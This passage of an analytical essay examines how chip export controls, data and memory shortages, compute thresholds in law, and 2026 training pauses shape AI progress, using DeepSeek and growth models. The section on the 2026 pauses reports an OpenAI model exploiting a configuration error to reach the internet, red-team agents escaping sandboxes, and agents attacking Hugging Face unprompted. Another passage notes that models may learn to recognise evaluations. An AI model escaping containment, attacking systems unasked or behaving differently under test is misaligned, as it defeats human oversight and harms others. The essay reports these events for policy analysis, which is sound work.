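DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they take up and can in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover only a small range of values. If one number in a large table is huge, the computer has to scale the whole table down to fit it, and small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit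 result.

### What the training cost leaves out

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of 2 dollars per GPU hour to get the widely reported figure of 5.576 million dollars. According to its report, this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. RAND adds that DeepSeek already operated a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the controls, which may have helped it find its savings. The 5.6 million dollars therefore can't be compared with another company's research budget.

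The reported number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied ordinary scaling formulas to V3 and got a similar figure, about 2.5 million. The formulas don't predict how well the model performs, so the match supports only the reported hours.

GPU hours also allow a fairer comparison between models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, for similar or worse performance. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

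### From Nvidia to Huawei

DeepSeek increased its training compute despite its efficiency gains. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, while the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 49 billion and 33 trillion, which took about three times as much compute.

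DeepSeek designed V4 with a focus on long texts. At a context of a million tokens, V4 needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory. DeepSeek also dropped the four-server rule and redesigned how it split the work between chips. The rule had been an enabling constraint in V3, since it let communication overlap almost fully with computation. But it was only one solution to a particular hardware problem, and DeepSeek no longer needed it once it had another.

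Meanwhile DeepSeek moved part of its work to Chinese chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Huawei chips had been used to refine a DeepSeek model, though Chinese chips still struggled with training. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the arrangement as an exchange. DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to demonstrate its chips, so DeepSeek writes software that makes Huawei's chips useful for its own models.

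Figures from December 2026 show what this achieved. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, Huawei's chip has only 17 per cent of the 8-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200, but half the memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read from memory). Producing text one token at a time depends more on reading memory than on arithmetic. After DeepSeek spread the experts of its V4.1 Flash model over 64 cards instead of 32 and improved its software, each card's output rose 2.75 times. World Journal's *中國算力助攻 AI大模型獲利爆發* puts a Huawei card's performance on this kind of work at about 42 per cent of a Blackwell card's, which is much closer to the ratio of their bandwidths than to that of their arithmetic speeds.

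These are DeepSeek's own measurements, but other developers are moving in the same direction. The state-run Global Times reports in *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* that the Chinese company MiniMax tuned its new M4 model for chips from Huawei and Alibaba. It also mentions new American restrictions on advanced chips.

Training a new model from scratch, by contrast, depends mainly on arithmetic. Deutsche Bank analysts cited by World Journal think large-scale training still needs foreign chips. The controls have therefore pushed Chinese developers towards running and refining models, which their own hardware does well.

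The move to Huawei's chips looks more like a reorganisation than V3's savings do, because lifting the controls would probably not undo it. The software for those chips would still exist, and Chinese companies would have reason to fear another ban. Only relaxing the controls could test this.

### Whether scarcity caused the savings

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation." Developers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed by adding more chips, so they looked for better methods. On this view, the export controls may have accelerated China's progress.

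RAND replies that efficiency improves even without a chip shortage. By its figures, the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months for 12 years, and American companies with plenty of chips also release small, cheap models. Scarcity may encourage developers to use chips sparingly, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. RAND argues that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field.

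That last argument refutes only the claim that less is always better. Someone who believes in the inverted U can accept that a start-up has too few chips, a tech giant too many, and DeepSeek about the right number.

The trend doesn't fully explain V3 either. Meta released Llama 3.1 five months before V3. At one halving every eight months, V3 should have needed about two thirds as much compute, but it needed about a tenth as many GPU hours. Much of that gap comes from Meta's choice of a dense design. Google researchers had published very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, before the controls and at a company with plenty of chips. The V3 report also cites work on low-precision training from 2017 and 2019. Meta's example fits Brookings's idea that abundant chips remove the pressure to use them efficiently, but Google's shows that a company with plenty of chips can still invent ways to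 do so.

The evidence for a causal effect is better for some of DeepSeek's techniques than for others:

| Technique | What it saves | Evidence that the controls caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Weak: the idea is older than the controls |
| 8-bit training | Memory and time | Weak: the idea is older, though DeepSeek applied it at a new scale |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | Weak: newer than the controls, but useful on any chip |
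| Four-server rule and avoiding heavy traffic inside servers | Communication | Strong: Zhao and colleagues link both to the H800's limits |

The techniques in the last row save what the rules had restricted, and their designers give that as the reason for the design. The controls therefore redirected DeepSeek's engineering. Whether they also sped up its progress depends on what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

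The best available clue is how far DeepSeek remains behind the leading American companies. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the company's largest model trails theirs by three to six months on reasoning tests, though this is the company's own estimate and the model did less well on tests of knowledge. The gap is still small. If leading developers' compute grows about fourfold a year and RAND's efficiency trend holds, a lag of three to six months corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.8 to 3.4 in compute and efficiency combined. According to RAND, each of the leading American companies has hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so DeepSeek seems to do better than its chips alone would suggest. But a follower can also learn from what the leaders have published or released, so the lag doesn't measure how inventive scarcity has made DeepSeek.

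A better test would compare Chinese labs with different stocks of Nvidia chips. If Brookings is right, labs with moderately fewer chips should produce more new efficiency methods per researcher, and those methods should mainly reduce the need for whatever the rules restricted.

### Efficiency gains that need scale

Some efficiency gains are out of reach for a laboratory with few chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute training needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Improvements whose separate gains should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving gave only a 7.9-fold saving when combined.

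Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. The largest was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM when both were trained to a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which took more compute to reach.

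Scaling laws with different exponents produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that the removable loss falls as $C^{-b}$ for the old method and $C^{-b'}$ for the new one, with $b' > b$. The compute that the new method needs to match the old one is then proportional to $C^{b/b'}$, so its advantage grows as

$$f(C) \propto \frac{C}{C^{b/b'}} = C^{\,1 - b/b'}$$

If $b = 0.05$ and $b' = 0.06$, the exponent is one sixth, and a laboratory with a thousand times as much compute gets an advantage about three times as large. If $b = b'$, the advantage is the same at every scale.

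Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated this result from much smaller models, none with more than 29 million parameters. Forecasts of loss are unreliable that far out, so the 88 per cent figure is less certain than their finding that small models gain little.

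In Acemoglu's terms, these methods complement compute, so a shortage of compute makes them less rewarding to look for. It also makes them harder to recognise. A laboratory limited to small runs would have measured at most a 7.9-fold advantage for the transformer.

Scale also affects how much a new technique helps competing laboratories. Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much compute as another, and both adopt a technique that doubles efficiency at any scale. The ratio of their effective compute stays at ten. If the gain instead grows with compute, $C$, as $C^{1/6}$, the ratio rises to nearly 15. RAND similarly notes that American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips than DeepSeek has. However, the 8-month trend that RAND relies on does not apply to rich and poor laboratories alike, and no single rate does, because Gundlach and colleagues find that measured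 progress depends heavily on the scale and the older method used for comparison.

### Running short of text

Text is also scarce. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla after the model that established it, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, the rule requires text to grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times as much compute calls for ten times as much text. Starting from DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, that would be 148 trillion. The supply of chips can grow faster than the supply of human writing, and once data is the limiting input, a larger network adds little.

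Developers have found ways to use compute to produce training material. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. According to RAND, the industry turned to this method in 2024, when developers began using it to train models to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek used a version of it in training V4. The company first trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their predictions on text the single model had written.

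The timing is only weak evidence that this was induced innovation, with text as the scarce input. V4 used more than twice as much text as V3, so DeepSeek adopted these methods before it ran out. Reinforcement learning would also have been attractive with unlimited text, because it rewards a model for solving a problem, not just for imitating how people write. A shortage of text probably makes the methods more valuable, but that doesn't show that the shortage led DeepSeek to adopt them.

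How well model output can replace human text depends on the task. A developer can check a sum or run a program, and so keep bad attempts out of the training data. This check plays the same role as the listener in the language experiments, who kept useful distinctions from disappearing. Where nobody can check answers reliably, training a model on its own output is more likely to cause model collapse.

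Longer reasoning can partly replace size too. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model has 284 billion parameters and the larger has 1.6 trillion. When allowed to reason for longer, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on reasoning tests, but still did worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest tasks for agents. A model can work out a proof by thinking for longer, but it can't recall a fact it never stored. The elasticity of substitution between parameters and reasoning time therefore depends on the task.

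These methods also move the shortage elsewhere. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of sample answers, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of producing them a critical bottleneck. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a chain of reasoning ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Each token also takes up memory, 70 kilobytes in V3, so a million tokens need 70 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H800. The turn to reasoning therefore made V4's savings in arithmetic and memory more valuable, as the price effect predicts. DeepSeek gives the computing demands of long reasoning as a main reason for the new design.

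### What binds in late 2026

Data centres can't replace memory with electricity, or processors with buildings. The number of AI processors in use is therefore close to

$$N = \min(N_{\text{chips}},\, N_{\text{memory}},\, N_{\text{power}},\, N_{\text{money}})$$

where each term is the number that one input could support. Suppose there is enough memory for 10 million processors, enough power for 11 million and enough of everything else for 13 million. Memory is then the binding constraint, but a 30 per cent increase in memory would add only 10 per cent more processors, because power would bind next.

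The shortage has moved from one input to another. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) uses prices to trace it from graphics processors in 2023 to memory in 2024 and 2025, then to ordinary processors, hard disks and data-centre buildings. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, and prices alone don't show how much each shortage reduced output. But we would expect this sequence if buyers keep getting enough of one input and then running short of another.

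In late 2026, memory is the most likely binding constraint worldwide. AI processors need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and three companies make about 90 per cent of the memory chips that AI processors use. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* attributes the shortage of graphics processors mainly to a shortage of memory. It reports that AI data centres take roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of the main type of memory chip, and that the head of Micron, one of the three makers, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028.

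Memory makers have been slow to respond, partly because the last shortage ended in a slump. One of them lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023, according to *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion article in TechRadar. A new factory takes years to build, and more efficient AI models could reduce the demand for memory before it opens. Techniques like DeepSeek's therefore relieve the shortage in the short run but may prolong it by discouraging investment. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of the opposite danger, that the industry will have too much capacity.

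Power is the most likely next constraint on AI development, and it may already limit some sites. Centrum.cz's *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru* reports that a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips needs about 120 kilowatts and that its coming Kyber rack will need 600, while the average rack in existing data centres uses about 8. Few existing buildings can supply that much. However, requests for electricity overstate the problem, because developers who expect a queue have reason to apply early and ask for more than they need. TechRadar notes that applications to connect to the British grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, but these figures are a poor guide to how much developers will build.

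Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce total demand for power. *The Race for Low-Power AI Hardware*, an article on the investors' site Live Trading News, cites the International Energy Agency's finding that the energy used per AI task is falling quickly. The agency nevertheless expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Where power is the limiting factor, a chip that uses half the electricity per task lets a data centre do twice as much work on the same connection.

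The binding constraint also varies by country. In China it is advanced chips, because export controls restrict purchases abroad and, according to World Journal, domestic factories can't make enough. In India, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) found companies that could afford processors but had to wait three or four months for delivery.

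For companies that can already raise money, funding seems to be less of a constraint than physical supply. But funding could change faster, since a memory factory or a power station takes years to build, while investors can withdraw within weeks. If they did, factories now under construction would still open, and the industry could go from a memory shortage to a surplus even if its models' capabilities stayed the same.

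## How rules, caps and pauses change the path of development

A chip shortage affects everything a laboratory does with its chips. A law can be much narrower and restrict only the computing used to train a single model. The laboratory then keeps its chips, money and staff, and will probably use them for whatever the law doesn't restrict.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, lists some likely responses to AI regulation: firms may reduce their formal exposure instead of the harm, move work to another organisation or country, pass the risk on to customers, or switch to a similar practice that regulators don't monitor. Paz regards this as rational behaviour under competition, not misconduct. The paper is conceptual and has no data, so it can't show how often firms do any of these things. But when a rule contains a number, we can work out which responses would benefit firms.

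### Thresholds on training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses $10^{26}$. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations per token, a total of about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below all three thresholds. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, which exceeds only the European threshold.

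None of these thresholds is a cap, since a developer can cross the line and accept the duties. Suppose that a developer plans to use compute $C$, that the line is at $T$, that each tenfold increase in compute is worth $v$ to the developer, and that the duties cost $K$. Shrinking the model to fit under the line pays only if

$$v \log_{10}\frac{C}{T} < K$$

If $v$ is 100 million dollars and $K$ is 10 million, this means $C < 1.26\,T$. Only developers who had planned to exceed the threshold by less than 26 per cent would shrink their models. We should therefore see a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it. A developer planning a model at ten times the threshold would complete the paperwork and train it as planned.

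A true cap makes $K$ infinite, so every developer who wanted more compute has to find another way to improve. One option is to halve the number of parameters and double the training text, which keeps training compute the same. The model may be slightly worse for its training compute, but it needs about half as much compute to write each token, so it can reason for about twice as long with the same amount.

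Having a model reason for longer moves compute from training to use. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score is $\log_{10} T_c + 0.5 \log_{10} U$, where $T_c$ is its training compute and $U$ is the compute it uses for each answer. Halving $T_c$ lowers the score by 0.3 points, and quadrupling $U$ restores it. The developer pays for the extra compute every time someone asks a question, so the method suits a hard research problem better than a free chatbot.

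Another way is *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. The preamble to the EU's Act counts the compute used to produce artificial training data, but that is usually far less than the compute used to train the large model. Distillation is therefore especially attractive to a developer under a cap when another company has already trained the large model.

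Developers have moved in all these directions, but it is hard to find good evidence that legal thresholds were the cause. Expensive chips, scarce text and the cost of serving millions of users all favour the same methods. The main training of DeepSeek's larger V4 model took an estimated $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, assuming about six per active parameter per token, which is just under the European threshold of $10^{25}$. But DeepSeek's shortage of chips explains that size at least as well as the law does, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which could take the total over the threshold. A proper test would be whether models from developers who sell in Europe began to cluster below the threshold only after the law appeared.

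The commentator thezvi claims in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another "for real". If this critic's interpretation is right, it is an example of what Paz calls optimising for regulatory categories, but with documents instead of models.

### Limits on loss or ability

A fixed compute threshold also permits more capable models over time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model trained just under the threshold two years from now could match one that would take eight times the permitted compute today. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits that would account for such gains.

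Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a limit based on *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as it would be about a coin toss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels that they won't cross until they are better at monitoring their models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss on OpenAI's main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

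Loss has a practical advantage as a legal limit because laboratories can forecast it fairly well. A developer could often tell before starting a training run whether the model would cross the limit, whereas developers usually can't test abilities until training has produced a model to test.

But some of the most important improvements don't affect loss. Pachocki himself acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*, that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI changed how it split text into tokens between the two models, but if the figures are still comparable, a limit set just below GPT-4's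 loss in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers thresholds based on what models can do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a qualified agency to block the training or use of models that pass such thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed specific values. Each kind of limit leaves something open:

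| Limit on | What developers can still improve |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Algorithms, distillation, longer reasoning |
| Loss | Post-training, longer reasoning, tools |
| Tested abilities | Abilities that the tests don't cover |

Tests of ability also depend on models performing as well as they can, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

### What happens when a cap ends

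An *overhang* is unused potential that builds up while a limit holds and that developers can use quickly once it is lifted. To see how large one could be, define effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

$$E = C \times A$$

Suppose a law caps $C$ for two years, during which the available hardware would have allowed it to grow fivefold a year. When the cap ends, developers can raise $C$ by a factor of up to $5^2 = 25$. Meanwhile, $A$ has doubled every eight months, growing eightfold. Effective compute therefore rises eightfold during the cap and 200-fold once $C$ has caught up, the same total as with no cap. But the 25-fold increase in $C$ arrives in perhaps a few months instead of two years. With the scaling-law exponent of 0.05 used earlier, that increase would cut the removable part of the loss by about 15 per cent.

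This calculation assumes that the cap doesn't slow chip makers' expansion. If the cap reduces demand and the hardware available for training grows only threefold a year, the jump is $3^2 = 9$. But a cap on training doesn't stop people from using AI, and if developers keep buying chips to run their models, they can switch some of those chips to training later.

It also assumes that developers can pay. Fivefold growth in compute comes partly from better chips and partly from larger budgets. Suppose better chips supply a factor of 1.4 a year and larger budgets the rest. If a developer keeps its budget flat under the cap and saves nothing, it can afford only $1.4^2 \approx 2$ times as much compute when the cap ends.

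Finally, some algorithms need large experiments. If researchers can make only half of the expected doublings in efficiency without such experiments, $A$ rises 2.8-fold instead of 8-fold. $C$ still jumps 25-fold, but developers end up well behind where they would have been.

| Assumption changed | Jump in training compute | Total rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 times | 200 times |
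| Hardware grows threefold a year | 9 times | 72 times |
| Budgets stay flat | 2 times | 16 times |
| Half the doublings need large experiments | 25 times | 71 times |

A method whose advantage grows with scale could make the jump larger. If its advantage is proportional to $C^{1/6}$, a 25-fold rise in physical compute becomes a 43-fold rise in effective compute, provided researchers limited to small experiments had recognised the method's potential.

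A government could also lift the cap gradually. If it let training compute grow tenfold a year while the available hardware grew fivefold, the 25-fold gap would halve each year and close after about 4.6 years. The overhang would produce several years of faster growth but no sudden jump.

### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks through the history of technology for cases in which steady progress stopped for an outside reason, then resumed unusually fast because an important input had improved in the meantime. It examines several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies.

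The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record, but didn't quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people had put much money into record-breaking cars, and AI Impacts suggests that if the record had mattered more, someone might have used a jet engine sooner and made progress smoother.

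Progress in optical cables fits the curve better, but no outside limit caused the pause. The next design needed three changes at once, and progress leapt ahead when engineers had made all three. The US government introduced Prohibition in 1920 and reversed it in 1933, but AI Impacts found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost.

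AI Impacts concludes that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. It suggests several reasons:

- Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines followed the next year.
- A ban discourages investors and students, who may not come back when it ends.
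- Companies make fewer of an input when one of its main buyers stops buying. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major part of the market for graphics processors.

The second reason resembles Bouchaud's model of imitation, in which restoring an old incentive doesn't bring the majority back. If investors follow one another out of AI, lifting the ban may not be enough to make them return.

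The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because very few of those several hundred graphs can have involved a technology that an outside force stopped and then released completely while its inputs kept improving. The search shows that this sequence is rare, but it gives much less information about what happens when the sequence occurs. In the one clear case, the technology caught up somewhat.

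An overhang in AI is most plausible after a cap of a year or two that applies only to training. Companies would keep earning money from existing models and buying chips to run them, and would have strong commercial reasons to use those chips for training as soon as the cap ended. A long ban on all AI development would create a larger gap in theory, but it would also give investors, engineers and chip makers time to leave the field. The expected jump probably rises with the length of a pause at first and then falls, although nobody has the data to say where it peaks.

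### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

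Security work continued during the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments, and some reached the live internet. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. Separately, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

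Anthropic's delay was longer and narrower. Diario TI reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay also redirected skilled people. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work.

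We can learn little about overhang from either pause. At fivefold growth a year, the available compute rises by about 5 per cent in 11 days and 20 per cent in six weeks. With the same scaling exponent as before, even 20 per cent more compute cuts the removable loss by less than 1 per cent. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's loss was already falling much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in compute, so any catching up would also be hard to distinguish from the company's other progress. The main reasons to doubt an overhang are that investors may leave and chip makers may cancel factories, and 11 days is too short for either to happen.

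The September pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training, find serious flaws and start again within two weeks. It is unclear whether a developer would pause for longer if its rivals did not. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. It also had a reason to emphasize this, because it was arguing for standards that would bind its competitors too.

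### Proposals to slow the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had made a similar case in September. Amodei was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being told to. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He hoped this would give safety researchers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

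*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in training, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Slowing training would leave less hardware unused than stopping it completely, so it should create less overhang. Some critics want a permanent limit instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

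Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A rule that delayed only public release would allow a different kind of overhang. Developers could keep improving models in private and using them for their own research, and the public would later get several years' worth of progress at once. Amodei's November proposals address this by requiring risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when it releases one.

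They also include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days and would normally start using it to develop the next one immediately, a 14-day wait removes 12 per cent of the time in which the new model could help, and a 90-day wait removes 75 per cent. The next model would be delayed by less than the full wait, because people and older models would keep working on it.

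Developers could adapt to this rule too. If the wait applies only to a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, a company could avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. If every new model triggers the wait, the company has a reason to make fewer and larger improvements, which would give evaluators less warning of each change. A regulator could discourage companies from dividing improvements by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

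## What growth equations from complexity science predict

How much a cap or a pause matters depends on how AI would have grown without it. Writers on AI have borrowed several growth equations from complexity science, which predict very different futures. In one, capability levels off. In another, it reaches infinity on a definite date, and in a third it grows slowly for a long time and then explosively.

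### Logistic growth

Bacteria in a dish multiply at a steady rate until food and space run short. The logistic equation describes this:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ is the growth rate while the population is small, and $K$ is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the bracketed term is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling and then slows, which gives an S-shaped curve.

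*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, applies this to AI. It argues that one constraint is enough to end exponential growth and that AI faces at least five: compute, algorithms, data, the slowness of real experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It predicts that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. A commenter agreed that the curve would be S-shaped but expected it to level off far above human level, because human brains are limited by neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second and by the need to fit through the birth canal.

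The two of them accept the same equation and disagree about $K$, and early data can't settle that. Suppose $x$ starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 13 | 891 | 8,125 |

After five years the curves differ by 3 per cent, although one has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the other. A logistic curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction of roughly $x/K$, so a 10 per cent measurement error hides the ceiling until growth is about a tenth of the way to it. In this example, that leaves about three years' warning before growth reaches half the ceiling. In practice the warning is shorter, because the forecaster has to estimate $r$ from the same data, and a slightly lower $r$ looks much like a nearby ceiling. Benchmark scores add a false ceiling,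 since no model can score above 100 per cent.

The essay's guess at the ceiling already looks too low for mathematics, where an OpenAI model has begun to answer long-standing questions. But a computer can check a proof without a laboratory, and the essay is more persuasive about fields such as drug discovery, where someone has to run experiments.

### Stacked S-curves

A series of technologies can grow exponentially even though each member of it levels off. Suppose that technology number $n$ has a ceiling of $10^n$ and reaches half of it at time $nT$. The total is

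$$y(t) = \sum_n \frac{10^n}{1 + e^{-r(t - nT)}}$$

If the series has no first or last member, then after a time $T$ each technology reaches the stage its predecessor was at, but with ten times the ceiling. So $y(t+T) = 10\,y(t)$ exactly, provided that each technology grows faster early on than the total does. With a new technology every four years and $r = 1.2$ a year, the total grows by an average of 78 per cent a year. The rate varies between roughly 60 and 95 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed in noisy data.

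If the current technology is the last, the total is only 13 per cent below the old trend when that technology reaches half its ceiling, but 47 per cent below two years later. A long record of exponential growth is therefore little assurance that a successor is coming.

Some changes in AI look like one growth curve taking over from another. For some years after GPT-4, for example, OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training and longer reasoning. So even if pretraining was flattening in 2024, it would have been a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole was. Forecasting overall progress would require estimating when the next method will arrive and how high its ceiling will be, and data on earlier methods doesn't provide either number.

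### City scaling

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that many quantities in cities followed $Y = Y_0 N^{\beta}$, where $Y$ is the quantity, $N$ is the city's population and $Y_0$ is a constant. For infrastructure such as roads and cables, $\beta$ was about 0.8, so larger cities needed less per person. For wages, patents and other products of social contact, $\beta$ was above 1, often around 1.15. With a $\beta$ of 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 11 per cent more per person.

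Suppose a city spends its output on maintaining its people, at a cost of $R$ each, and on adding new ones, at a cost of $E$ each:

$$Y_0 N^{\beta} = R N + E\,\frac{dN}{dt}$$

In a large city output far exceeds maintenance, so we can drop the middle term and write $a$ for $Y_0/E$. That leaves $dN/dt = aN^{\beta}$, which integrates to

$$N(t)^{-(\beta-1)} = N_0^{-(\beta-1)} - (\beta-1)\,a\,t$$

The right-hand side reaches zero, and $N$ therefore reaches infinity, at

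$$t_c = \frac{1}{(\beta-1)\,a\,N_0^{\beta-1}}$$

With $\beta = 1.15$, each doubling takes about 90 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next takes about 9 and the one after that about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 101 years, and the growing quantity becomes infinite by then. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, because its doubling time stays the same.

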